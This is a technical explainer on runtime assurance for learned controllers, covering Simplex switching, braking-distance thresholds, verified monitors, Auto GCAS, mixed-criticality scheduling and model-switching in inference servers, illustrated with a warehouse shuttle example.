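For example, a faster model of the shuttle might drive at 10 m/s and have a certified braking rate of 4 m/s². Its decision module runs a check every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, so the planner's last command can stay in force for up to 0.3 seconds after a check passes.

For speed v, delay t, acceleration p during the delay and braking rate a, the road needed is

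vt + ½pt² + (v + pt)²/(2a).

At constant speed (p = 0), this means the shuttle travels 3 m before braking and 12.5 m while braking, 15.5 m in total. But the planner may be accelerating the shuttle when it goes wrong. If the motor can deliver 2 m/s², the shuttle reaches 10.6 m/s before the brakes engage and needs 17.1 m to stop. With 16 m of clear road, the decision module can accept a command to hold speed but must reject one to accelerate. A module that does not receive the command must always require 17.1 m of clear road.

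Each row below the second changes one assumption and keeps the 2 m/s² of acceleration.

| Situation | Clear road needed |
| --- | --- |
| Constant speed until the brakes engage | 15.5 m |
| Planner may accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17.1 m |
| Lidar may overstate the distance by 1 m | 18.1 m on the lidar's reading |
| True speed may be 0.5 m/s above the reading | 18.6 m |
| Wet concrete cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 21.8 m |
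| Forklift may approach at 2 m/s until the shuttle stops | 23.0 m |

A distance error of 1 m adds exactly 1 m to the threshold. The extra metre applies at every obstacle, including those the lidar measures perfectly, because the module cannot detect which readings are wrong. A speed error of 0.5 m/s adds more, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. Allowing for every row at once makes the scheme safer, but the shuttle will then stop for many pallets that the planner would have steered around.

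### NASA's machine-checked framework

An induction on paper can hide a missing condition. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, put the argument into PVS, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof mechanically. In their model, the vehicle moves continuously while the monitor takes a sample at least once every τ seconds. They proved a general rule with which a designer can show that a safety property always holds, by proving three things about a particular system:

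1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition or a handover condition is true.
2. While the advanced controller runs with at most τ seconds between samples, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition becomes false, the handover condition is true.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the baseline controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

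The handover condition serves the same purpose as the recoverable region. In the braking example, a vehicle must stop short of a line in front of a wall. The handover condition is that the vehicle has covered at most half the distance L to the line and is going no faster than √(AL), where A is the braking rate. If L is 50 m and A is 2 m/s², the vehicle can have covered at most 25 m and be going at most 10 m/s. At both limits, it needs exactly the remaining 25 m to stop. Any advanced controller can be used, provided its acceleration never exceeds A.

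The team also reports that the proof work was crucial in discovering how long the gap between samples could be, which they had not specified. The same happened in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, where Slagel, White and colleagues applied the framework to three drone scenarios: following another drone, sidestepping an oncoming one, and staying inside a circular airspace. For the follower, the safety proof succeeded only after they limited the sampling interval to the difference between the highest and lowest speeds divided by the braking rate.

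Their sidestep formula shows how early such a switch may have to come. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at up to 15 m/s each, must stay 50 m apart, and can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². Moving 50 m sideways takes about 7.1 seconds. With samples every 0.1 seconds, one drone has to start the sidestep while the other is still about 265 m away.

These proofs are about mathematical models, and Slagel and colleagues say they leave aside the many difficulties of industrial deployment. One is that the monitor running on board is compiled code, which may not match the condition in the proof. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors and translate them into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program produces the same outputs as the specification.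 The tool doesn't check the specification itself, so a monitor specified with the wrong braking rate would still pass. Scott and colleagues tried the tool on Copilot's own test examples and found memory errors and wrong translations in Copilot, including one where the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 and the specification gave 0. The Copilot project has fixed these bugs.

### Ways to obtain the recoverable region

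A single formula gives the recoverable region for straight-line braking. No such formula is known for a car in a bend or fifteen aircraft converging on a point, so designers use one of several methods to work out where the fallback is safe.

| Method | Proven before use | Computed in operation | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline proof | Baseline controller and its whole region | One-step test | The region often comes out too small |
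| Real-time reachability | Baseline controller and the checking algorithm | States reachable over a short horizon | Needs processor time in every cycle |
| Black-Box Simplex | Decision module | Safety of a complete backup plan | Longer checks, and the plan must end safely |
| Proofs on demand | Baseline controller and a starting region | New proofs when the system leaves the region | The region changes during service |

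#### Offline proof

If the system's equations of motion and its limits are both linear, a designer can get the baseline controller and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. Mehmood and colleagues point out that there is no such direct method for nonlinear systems. For these, designers use reachability analysis, which computes all the states the system could reach from a given start under the baseline controller.

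No algorithm can always compute exactly which states the vehicle could reach, so the tools overestimate the set. This errs on the safe side, but the overestimates accumulate over time until the computed set touches a wall that the real vehicle would have missed. The tool must then exclude the starting state from the recoverable region, so the system switches away from a planner that was doing nothing dangerous.

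#### Real-time reachability

A shuttle in operation needs an analysis of only its current state, which a computer can do more precisely than analysing all states in advance. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, Johnson, Bak and colleagues (2016) combined offline analysis with a short onboard calculation. For an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep balanced, they could verify a region more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. They also ran the calculation on small embedded processors.

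Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tried the idea on a one-tenth-scale racing car with four learned controllers. Twenty times a second, the software spent up to 25 milliseconds computing where the car could go in the next second if it kept its current command. It covered the possible positions with boxes and, when time allowed, repeated the calculation with smaller boxes. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, a simple controller that steers toward gaps took over.

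The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. More than half of these crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the two controllers that had learned by imitation. The team had chosen the one-second horizon partly from how long the car took to stop, but the simulator modelled friction differently, so the horizon was too short. Later runs with a longer horizon had no collisions. The switching rule failed because it relied on a wrong physical model, as one would expect from the assumptions behind Simplex. The gap-following controller was also unverified, so the software could switch to it when no steering would prevent a crash.

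On the real car, 80 runs without obstacles produced no collisions, which rules out only crash rates above about 5.6% per run at 99% confidence, by the failure-free testing formula. The learned controllers were in charge for only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the setting. This was because most of the track was less than a metre wide and the calculation held the steering fixed for a second, so a car halfway round a bend looked as if it would hit the wall. A monitor that overrides the planner most of the time may well be safe, but the operator gets little benefit from the planner.

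The software also missed up to about 2% of its deadlines on average, because it ran on ordinary Linux. An assessor would want a guaranteed upper bound on execution time. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021), a work-in-progress paper, proposes choosing the precision of the calculation from the time left before the deadline. The smallest worst-case execution time the method could guarantee on an Infineon microprocessor was about 33 milliseconds, which would fit the shuttle's ten checks a second but not Musau and colleagues' 25-millisecond budget.

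#### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues drop the requirement to prove the baseline controller correct in advance. Their decision module always stores a plan, a sequence of commands it has already checked, that ends in something the system can safely do forever. The shuttle's plan would end with the shuttle standing still.

At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The baseline controller adds the commands that would follow it to make a complete plan. The decision module simulates this plan on a model of the system. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan, and the system carries out the new plan's first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

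Safety again follows by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are wrong. This requires a correct decision module, an accurate model and a safe initial plan. If a controller gets stuck and sends nothing, the module can stop waiting after a set time and follow the stored plan.

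The team tested the design in a simulation where twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed commands ten times, and all the robots arrived while staying at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. For seven robots, a laptop took about 2 milliseconds to check a plan with disturbances included.

In the other test, F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which its designers built mainly for two aircraft.

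| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. With fifteen aircraft, the half-foot margin exists only in a simulation with perfect measurements, although the limit is three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

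Computing time is another obstacle. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft choose a new command every two seconds. With a single processor, the module would repeatedly run out of time and fall back on old plans, which is safe but defeats the purpose of having an advanced controller.

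#### Proofs on demand

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes software that starts with a small region of states from which the baseline controller has been proved offline to cope, and enlarges it where the advanced controller actually goes. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the region, the software tries to prove that the baseline controller could still cope from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state and its surroundings to the region and allows the command. If it fails, the software looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. The baseline controller takes over only if both attempts fail.

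They tested this on models of two connected water tanks and of a car on the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. Computing the car's starting region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. After that, checking whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof took less than a second. The car needed many proofs on its first lap but only about 40 per lap later, because it kept returning to places the software had already covered.

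The size of the area each proof must cover also affects how often the baseline controller takes over. In one experiment of 7.5 laps, proofs about small areas produced 2,945 extensions and 123 takeovers. With areas four times as wide, there were only 803 extensions but 268 takeovers, because proofs about larger areas fail more often.

A second is a long time to delay a command in a moving car. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that systems with less computing power use the baseline controller in the meantime and add the finished proof later. Patching is even slower, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, and they recommend patching before deployment. Their car model also lets the speed change instantly, so the region it produces would not be valid for a real car.

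The method does not fit easily with prior certification, because enlarging the region changes the switching logic and patching changes the baseline controller. Both are updates in the sense used here. An assessor could perhaps accept the proof procedure and its underlying model once, and treat every region the procedure produces as covered. When patching the baseline controller, it is safer to make all the repairs in simulation and then submit the finished version for approval.

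### Faults that a state check can miss

The one-step test checks where the system is heading, so it can miss a failed part that has no immediate effect on the system's path. The test's input data can also be wrong. Designers therefore add triggers that check for faults directly.

In a self-test, a component runs a check with a known answer. The shuttle's computer can verify its memory at start-up and, while the shuttle is driving, occasionally feed a stored image to the planner's network and compare the result with the recorded result. These tests can reveal damaged hardware or corrupted weights, but not a mistake the network learned in training, because the recorded result came from the same network.

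A heartbeat is a regular message showing that a component is still running, and a timer triggers the switch when the message fails to arrive. The designer has to tie the message to finished work, because a separate piece of software could keep sending it while the planner is stuck in a loop. If the timer tolerates an extra 0.3 seconds of delay to avoid false alarms, and the motor keeps accelerating during that time, the 10 m/s shuttle needs about 22 m of clear road instead of 17.1 m. Having the motor cut its power as soon as one message is late would recover part of that distance.

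Two channels that compute the same quantity can check each other. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but only a third channel or other evidence can show which. Learned components are harder to compare because two good planners may pass a pallet on different sides, so it makes more sense to check whether each path is clear than whether the paths match. Agreement is also weak evidence that the channels are right if both learned from the same data.

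#### Unfamiliar inputs

A network can give a confident but wrong answer when an input is unlike its training data, such as an image of a forklift wrapped in reflective foil. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to flag such cases before the answer does harm. Some detectors use the network's confidence. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. A third kind uses a separate model trained to reconstruct familiar images, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor.

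Li, Lu and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the first two approaches have a basic flaw. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate the two. A picture of an aeroplane may have some of those features, and the network will then confidently call it a cat or a dog. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. High uncertainty is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity, because an ordinary picture can be ambiguous.

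Detection rates that look good in a benchmark can also be useless on a vehicle. Researchers often set a detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and report the share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. Even if that share were only 5%, a shuttle that checks ten images a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than expected, because consecutive images are nearly identical and tend to cause the same mistake.

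So an unfamiliar-input detector is better suited to triggering a mild response, such as slowing down, than an emergency stop. The one-step test catches some of the same problems without a detector, because it checks the path the planner proposes. It fails when the monitor's own data are also wrong. Musau and colleagues' software was given the positions of all the cones beforehand, but a shuttle in a working yard has to find its obstacles with sensors.

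### Missed and needless switches

Every trigger has a threshold, and adjusting it to miss fewer necessary switches causes more needless ones. A shuttle that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false trigger, the shuttle switches needlessly about once every 28 hours. That is tolerable for one shuttle, but a fleet of 100, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would make about 7,200 needless switches a year, or about 20 a day.

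The simplest way to reduce false switches is to wait for two triggers in a row. This helps much less than it would if false triggers were independent, in which case the chance of two together would be one in a trillion, because mud on a lens is still there a tenth of a second later. The extra check also adds about 1.6 m to the length of road the shuttle needs. Each additional type of trigger adds its own false alarms to the total if any one trigger is enough to cause a switch.

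Whether a more sensitive threshold makes people safer depends on how much harm needless switches do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses 1% of these mistakes, and each missed mistake injures someone. Missed mistakes then cause one injury per million hours. Suppose also that one needless stop in 100,000 injures someone, perhaps because a forklift runs into the back of the shuttle. If the shuttle stops needlessly once every 28 hours, these stops add about 0.36 injuries per million hours.

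Now the designer makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it misses only 0.1% of the mistakes but triggers falsely ten times as often. Injuries from missed mistakes fall to 0.1 per million hours, but injuries from needless stops rise to 3.6. The total rises from about 1.4 to 3.7, so the more sensitive monitor is more dangerous. The same change would be an improvement if needless stops were harmless. A designer therefore has to measure how dangerous the fallback is when it is triggered falsely. People tend to skip that measurement because the fallback is supposed to be the safe mode.

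### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is a runtime assurance system with a long service record. Its unverified controller is the human pilot. Software predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have to do anything, though Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system.

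Needless activations were a central concern because a sudden pull-up during combat or close formation flying can kill someone, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until almost the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so a continued dive is evidence that something is wrong with the pilot.

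That moment can come surprisingly high up. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness under high g-forces over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up. A fixed altitude limit high enough to save these pilots would trigger constantly in low-level flight.

The system entered service in 2014. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force's research laboratory, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The page reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

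The individual saves are convincing, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive. Judging how well the designers balanced needless pull-ups against missed crashes would also require the number of each per hour of flight. The late threshold suits a fighter better than a shuttle. It leaves little room for an error in the map or the aircraft's position, which the designers accepted because an unwanted pull-up is dangerous. A shuttle in a fenced yard can usually stop early with only a short delay, so its designer can use a wider margin.

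## Switching when demand exceeds computing capacity

A Simplex monitor has to finish its check on time, and on a shared computer, whether it does depends on how much other work the processor has. Designers of real-time systems therefore decide in advance what the computer will give up when it can't do everything, then prove that the remaining work always meets its deadlines.

### One task, several time bounds

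A task is a piece of software that the computer runs repeatedly, and each run is a job. To prove that a job meets its deadline, the designer needs the task's worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long any of its jobs can occupy the processor. Nobody knows the exact maximum for a realistic program, because the running time depends on the input, on which data are already in the processor's fast memory, and on what else is running. Suppose an engineer times the shuttle's collision check a million times and never sees it take more than 6 ms. An assessor may object that the tests could have missed the slowest path, and may instead add up the worst case for every step and get 13 ms.

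Vestal allowed a task to have several execution-time bounds because he conjectured that the bound tends to grow with the confidence required in it. Burns and Davis note that on predictable hardware a task has only one true worst-case time, so the different bounds reflect what the engineers know about it. They also think it would be hard to say how much more confidence a 10% larger bound gives.

Keeping both figures saves computing power. If the designer reserves 13 ms for a check that almost always takes less than 6, more than half of the reserved time is usually wasted. Vestal's model requires all tasks to meet their deadlines only when every job keeps to its normal time. Critical tasks must still meet theirs if jobs run for as long as their high-assurance times.

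### Dropping the less critical work

In 2011, Baruah, Burns and Davis proposed a switching rule called adaptive mixed-criticality scheduling in *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*. The system starts in a normal mode, where all tasks run and higher-priority jobs interrupt lower-priority ones. The operating system measures how long each job has been running. If a critical job uses up its normal time without finishing, the system switches to a degraded mode, where only critical tasks run.

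This example uses invented figures, in milliseconds, for two tasks on one of the shuttle's processors. Task L refines the learned plan, and task H checks for collisions.

| Task | Period | Deadline | Normal time | High-assurance time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L, less critical | 10 | 8 | 4 | not needed |
| H, critical | 20 | 20 | 6 | 13 |

L gets priority even though H is the critical task. In normal operation, if both tasks arrive at time 0 and H goes first, L runs from 6 to 10 and misses its deadline at 8. If L goes first, it finishes at 4 and H finishes at 10, so both meet their deadlines.

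If H needs its full 13 ms and L keeps running, the two tasks require 4/10 + 13/20 of the processor's time, or 105%. Dropping L reduces the load to 65%, which the processor can handle.

| Time (ms) | If L keeps running | With the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | L runs | L runs |
| 4 to 10 | H runs and uses up its normal 6 ms | Same, and the system switches at 10 |
| 10 to 14 | L runs again | H continues |
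| 14 to 17 | H continues | H finishes at 17 |
| 17 to 20 | H has had 12 of its 13 ms when its deadline passes | Processor free |

The shuttle loses one refinement of its plan and follows the previous plan slightly longer. This is acceptable only if someone has checked that the shuttle can drive safely on a slightly old plan, which is part of what the degraded mode guarantees.

L needs no high-assurance time bound because the operating system can stop any job of L that exceeds 4 ms. Vestal's original scheme had no such monitoring, so even the less critical tasks needed high-assurance time bounds, which Baruah and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. However, the monitoring software must itself meet the highest level of assurance on that computer.

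### The general formula

A task's response time is the time from its arrival to its completion, including interruptions. Baruah and colleagues check response times in normal mode, in degraded mode and during the switch between them. A system that meets its deadlines in both modes can still miss them during the switch.

In normal mode, the longest response time R(LO) of a task satisfies

R(LO) = C(LO) + Σ ⌈R(LO)/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(LO),

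where C(LO) is the task's own normal time. The sum covers every task j with higher priority, Tⱼ is that task's period (the shortest gap between its arrivals), and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number of jobs. R(LO) appears on both sides because a longer wait leaves room for more interruptions. To solve the equation, start with C(LO) on the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat until it stops changing. For H this gives 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, and then 10 again.

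Across the switch, the bound R* for a critical task is

R* = C(HI) + Σ ⌈R*/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(HI) + Σ ⌈R(LO)/Tₖ⌉ × Cₖ(LO).

| Term | Meaning | For H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C(HI) | The task's own high-assurance time | 13 |
| First sum | Interruptions by critical tasks j with higher priority, which can continue until the task finishes, each at its high-assurance time | None |
| Second sum | Interruptions by less critical tasks k with higher priority, which stop at R(LO), each at its normal time | ⌈10/10⌉ × 4 = 4 |

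So R* is 17, as in the timeline. The second sum can stop at R(LO) because H would have finished by then if every job had kept to its normal time. If H is still running at R(LO), some critical job has overrun and the system has already switched.

The example leaves no slack around the moment of switching. If H's normal time were 6.1 ms, L's second job would start at 10 ms, before H had used up that time. R(LO) would rise to 14.1 and R* to 13 + 2 × 4 = 21, past the deadline. The deadline can also be missed at exactly 6 ms if the system reacts slightly late and lets L's second job run. Baruah and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the system switches the instant H uses up its normal time. A real timer has some delay, so a designer would want H's normal time to be a little under 6 ms.

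In one example from Baruah and colleagues, the least urgent of three tasks has a deadline of 100. Its response time is 50 in normal mode and 40 in degraded mode, but the bound across the switch is 90. (The paper prints 85, which Burns and Davis corrected.) This bound is far from tight, since the worst arrival pattern worked out in the paper gives a response time of only 52. That pattern requires delaying one task's arrival by 4 units, which makes another task finish 2 units later. Because of effects like this, Baruah and colleagues doubt that an exact analysis is practical for large systems, and they use a conservative bound instead.

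### Switching later than the original rule

The formula is pessimistic because it allows for less critical jobs arriving right up to R(LO), while the original rule often drops them earlier. Bate, Burns and Davis (2022), in *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, take advantage of this pessimism by delaying the switch. The system degrades only if a critical job is still unfinished when its normal response time, R(LO), has passed since the processor last became busy with work of that priority or higher.

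Suppose L takes only 2 ms this time and H needs 7 ms. H has used up its normal 6 ms at time 8, so under the original rule the system leaves normal mode. Under the new rule, the system waits until time 10 before switching, and H finishes at time 9. L's unused time covers H's overrun, so the system stays in normal mode.

Bate and colleagues simulated 500 sets of 20 tasks, in which one critical job in 10,000 overran its normal time. Under the new rule, the system entered degraded mode 16.8% as often as under the original rule and spent 1.7% as much time there. The number of less critical jobs that it dropped or finished late fell to 2.5% of the original figure, and no critical job missed a deadline. The new rule can't schedule some sets of tasks that the original can, although only an exact analysis would reveal them. That looks like a good trade, since engineers rarely have one. The paper also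 reports that the avionics industry is adopting adaptive mixed-criticality schemes and considers the simple bound good enough.

### Is dropping tasks realistic?

Many engineers who build safety-critical systems dislike the model. They object that a "less critical" task is usually still critical to some degree, so the system should maintain some of its service. Burns and Davis, who report this objection, reply that it partly misunderstands the purpose of the switch. In a high-integrity system the overrun should never happen, and the switch exists mainly so that the proof doesn't have to reserve time for everything at once. They accept that switches may actually occur in less critical applications, such as some in cars.

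The shuttle would probably be one of these. A million measurements without an overrun show, at 99% confidence, only that the overrun rate is at most 4.6 per million runs. The collision check runs 180,000 times an hour, so it could still overrun almost once an hour. At that rate, people in the yard would notice what the degraded mode leaves out.

A more serious objection is that the scheduler may drop a function whose failure would be deadly. *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) compared the academic models with the safety standards they are supposed to serve. Burns and Davis repeat an example from it, based on the car standard ISO 26262. The standard's levels reflect both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, so a function whose failure would be deadly but very improbable can have a low level. If the scheduler then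 drops that function, the failure is no longer improbable, and the low level is no longer justified.

Conversely, Bletsas, Awan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* that an unimportant task can inherit a high criticality level because it exchanges data with a task whose failure would be catastrophic. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, complain that researchers use "criticality" for several related but different things. In a 2018 follow-up paper, Esper, Nelissen and colleagues note that most of the standards are not freely available and often don't state clearly what they require of mixed-criticality systems, which may explain some of the confusion.

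Critics also object that no safety standard mentions several worst-case execution times for the same task. Bletsas and colleagues answer that only the largest figure has to be a real upper bound, and that the smaller ones are switching thresholds the designer can choose freely. Lowering a threshold causes more frequent switches, while raising it wastes more processor time. Their answer seems logically right, though an applicant would still have to persuade an assessor who has never seen such an argument.

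### Keeping some of the service

A fairly practical answer to the first objection is to degrade the less critical tasks instead of dropping them. Burns and Davis list several ways to do this. The system can run a task less often, skip only some of its jobs, lower its priority, move it to another processor, or replace it with a version that needs less time.

In the shuttle example, the system does not have to drop L altogether. If L runs every 20 ms in degraded mode instead of every 10, the two tasks together need 4 + 13 = 17 ms in every 20, and both meet their deadlines. Alternatively, a smaller neural network could refine the plan at the usual rate. During the switch, H might have to wait for one job of the large network and one of the small one. If each job of the small network takes 3 ms, H finishes after 13 + 4 + 3 = 20 ms, exactly at its deadline.

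The system can also queue the dropped jobs and run them when the processor would otherwise be idle, one of the refinements Bate and colleagues tested. If H overruns but needs only 8 ms, it finishes at 12, and L's second job can still run from 12 to 16, before its deadline at 18. This takes no processor time from the critical tasks, but the system can't guarantee in advance that L will run.

Another approach is to switch one task at a time. In the basic scheme, a single overrun puts the whole system into degraded mode. Burns and Davis describe work by Boudjadar and colleagues in which only the overrunning task changes mode. Its priority rises, and other tasks run less often only if needed to make room. The method helps most when overruns are independent, because they then usually happen one at a time. In a crowded yard, the object tracker and the collision check would probably slow down together,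 which would reduce the benefit.

To address the objection about importance, Bletsas and colleagues propose giving each task two ratings. Criticality determines how cautiously engineers estimate its running time, and importance determines whether it keeps running after the switch. The shuttle's warning horn might rate low on criticality and high on importance. If one job of such a task runs too long, the system can cut that job short, and the next one still runs as usual. The designer can also have new tasks start at the switch, such as the route follower when the planner stops. The formulas stay almost the same, but the sums now sort tasks by importance.

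Importance ratings do not add processor time, so if the designer rates L as important and lets it keep its 4 ms in every 10, H misses its deadline again. The second rating does require someone to state explicitly which work the shuttle can do without. Under the original model, a safety level that an engineer had assigned for another purpose would have determined that choice.

### Effective accuracy

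Some online services also switch from a large network to a smaller one to handle a rush of requests. A photo service might run several image classifiers, ranging from slow and accurate to fast and less accurate. Users can send requests at any time, and an answer that arrives after the deadline is of little use.

Zhang, Elnikety and colleagues introduced this form of switching in *Model-Switching* (2020). They also introduced effective accuracy, the share of all requests that get a correct answer in time. It equals the share of requests answered in time multiplied by the accuracy of those answers.

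Suppose a large model is right 80% of the time and takes 20 ms per request, and a small one is right 72% of the time and takes 8 ms. A server that runs one request at a time can handle 50 requests a second with the large model and 125 with the small one. The table shows the best effective accuracy the server could reach if requests arrived evenly and it discarded those it could not finish in time.

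| Requests per second | Large model only | Small model only | Best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 100 | 40% | 72% | 73% |
| 150 | 27% | 60% | 60% |

At 100 requests a second, the best mixture sends one request in six to the large model. A server that discards no requests does much worse than the table shows, because its queue grows until nearly every answer is late and effective accuracy falls towards zero.

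Model-Switching moves to simpler models when load rises and back to more complex ones when it falls. Zhang and colleagues built it into Clipper, an existing system for serving models, and found that switching gave higher effective accuracy under fluctuating load than any single model.

### RAMSIS and SuperServe

A server that reacts only to the average load misses the short lulls between requests. *Model Selection for Latency-Critical Inference Serving* (2024), by Mendoza, Romero and Trippel, presents RAMSIS, which tries to use these lulls. Suppose three requests are waiting at the server in the example, each with 40 ms left. The server can run the large model once and the small one twice in 36 ms. But any requests that arrive in the meantime will wait longer than if the server had used only the small model. Whether the better answer justifies the risk of that delay depends on how likely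 new arrivals are.

Before the service starts, RAMSIS uses a statistical model of request arrivals and running times to compute a policy for choosing which model the server runs in each situation. The policy is designed to maximise accuracy within a latency target. On an image-classification task with 26 models, RAMSIS needed about 19% fewer resources on average than earlier methods for the same accuracy, and about 50% fewer in the best case.

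A policy that changes models from one request to the next needs them all in the processor's memory, because loading a model can take longer than running it. *SuperServe* (2025), by Khare, Garg and colleagues, avoids the loading by training a single large network that contains many smaller ones, all sharing its weights. The server selects a smaller network by skipping layers or using only part of them. Switching takes almost no time, and the shared network needs up to 2.6 times less memory than separate models. The scheduler picks a network that can finish in the time the most urgent request has left. When requests pile up, they have less time left, so the scheduler moves to faster networks without having to predict the load.

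On a request trace derived from a Microsoft cloud service, SuperServe was 4.67 percentage points more accurate than competing systems when both met the same share of deadlines. At equal accuracy, it met 2.85 times as many deadlines. These are large gains for a photo service. In a system that needs certification, however, the many small networks are a problem because each is an operating mode with its own errors. An assessor could accept perhaps three or four of them, but SuperServe would then lose some of the fine adjustment it relies on. Switching between networks is easier than switching controllers in a moving vehicle, because each photo is processed independently.

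Effective accuracy is also a poor measure of safety, because it counts a late answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. A planner that always answers in time and is right 72% of the time has the same effective accuracy as one that answers 90% of requests in time and gets 80% of those right. But the first gives a wrong answer to 28% of requests, and the second to only 18%. The second misses the deadline on the other 10%, but a timer can detect a late answer and a fallback can handle it, so the second planner is safer for a shuttle.

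The average can also hide which cases get the worse answers. A photo service's load may be unrelated to how hard the photos are, but the shuttle's computer is busiest when the yard is full of people and forklifts. A rule that switches to the small network under load would therefore use it when mistakes are most dangerous. Switching to reduced speed instead might make the small network unnecessary.

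### Proven deadlines and measured averages

A system like the shuttle needs results from two areas of research. Research on mixed-criticality scheduling proves that critical jobs meet every deadline, provided that the time bounds are correct and jobs never arrive closer together than assumed, but it rarely evaluates the quality of the jobs' output. Research on model serving measures how many good answers users get, usually by replaying recorded requests, but it provides little evidence about bursts worse than any in the recording.

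Neural networks should in principle suit the first tradition well, because many of them do the same arithmetic whatever the input. Gujarati, Karimi and colleagues, in *Serving DNNs like Clockwork* (2020), found that when a graphics processor ran one network at a time, even the slowest run in ten thousand took almost exactly as long as the median. Run times vary mostly because of processor sharing and the ordinary code around the network. A tracker, for example, takes longer to follow sixty objects than ten. The designer can cap the number of objects to bound the time, but then has to show that the tracker never leaves out an object that matters.

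Running one network at a time can leave much of a graphics processor idle. *DARIS* (2025), by Fakhim Babaei and Chantem, is a scheduler that lets several networks share a processor and gives some of them priority. In their experiments, all high-priority jobs met their deadlines and fewer than 2% of low-priority jobs missed theirs. This is the behaviour required under Vestal's model, but the experiments don't prove that it will always hold. A proof would need a worst-case execution time for each network while the others compete for the same memory and circuits, and manufacturers publish little about how their hardware resolves that competition.

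Statistical time bounds, which give the probability that a job will exceed a given time, might bring the two traditions closer. Burns and Davis give an example in which a job exceeds 55 time units with probability 10⁻⁵ and 70 units with probability 10⁻⁹. They warn that such a figure applies to a single run and is not a failure rate per hour. The collision check runs 180,000 times an hour, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ per run means an overrun about every 5,600 hours. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run, which is too small to confirm directly by testing.

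Arrivals are easier to control than running times. A camera delivers a fixed number of images a second, so the shuttle's designer already has a limit on arrivals. A public service has to create one by turning requests away. Suppose the server in the example has proven running-time bounds of 8 ms for the small model and 20 ms for the large one, and answers requests in order of arrival. It accepts a request only if the small model could answer that request and all those ahead of it by their deadlines. It starts the large model only if the small one could then answer all the other accepted requests on time. With three requests waiting and 40 ms left for each, the large model may start, because 20 + 8 + 8 = 36 ms. With four waiting, it may not, because answering them all would take 44 ms. The small model can answer all four in 32 ms.

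This applies the one-step test from Simplex to a queue. The recoverable states are those from which the small model can still meet every guarantee, and the server never leaves them, however many requests arrive. During a burst it turns users away, and they must count as failures in effective accuracy. Estimating how many it would turn away on an ordinary day requires request traces.

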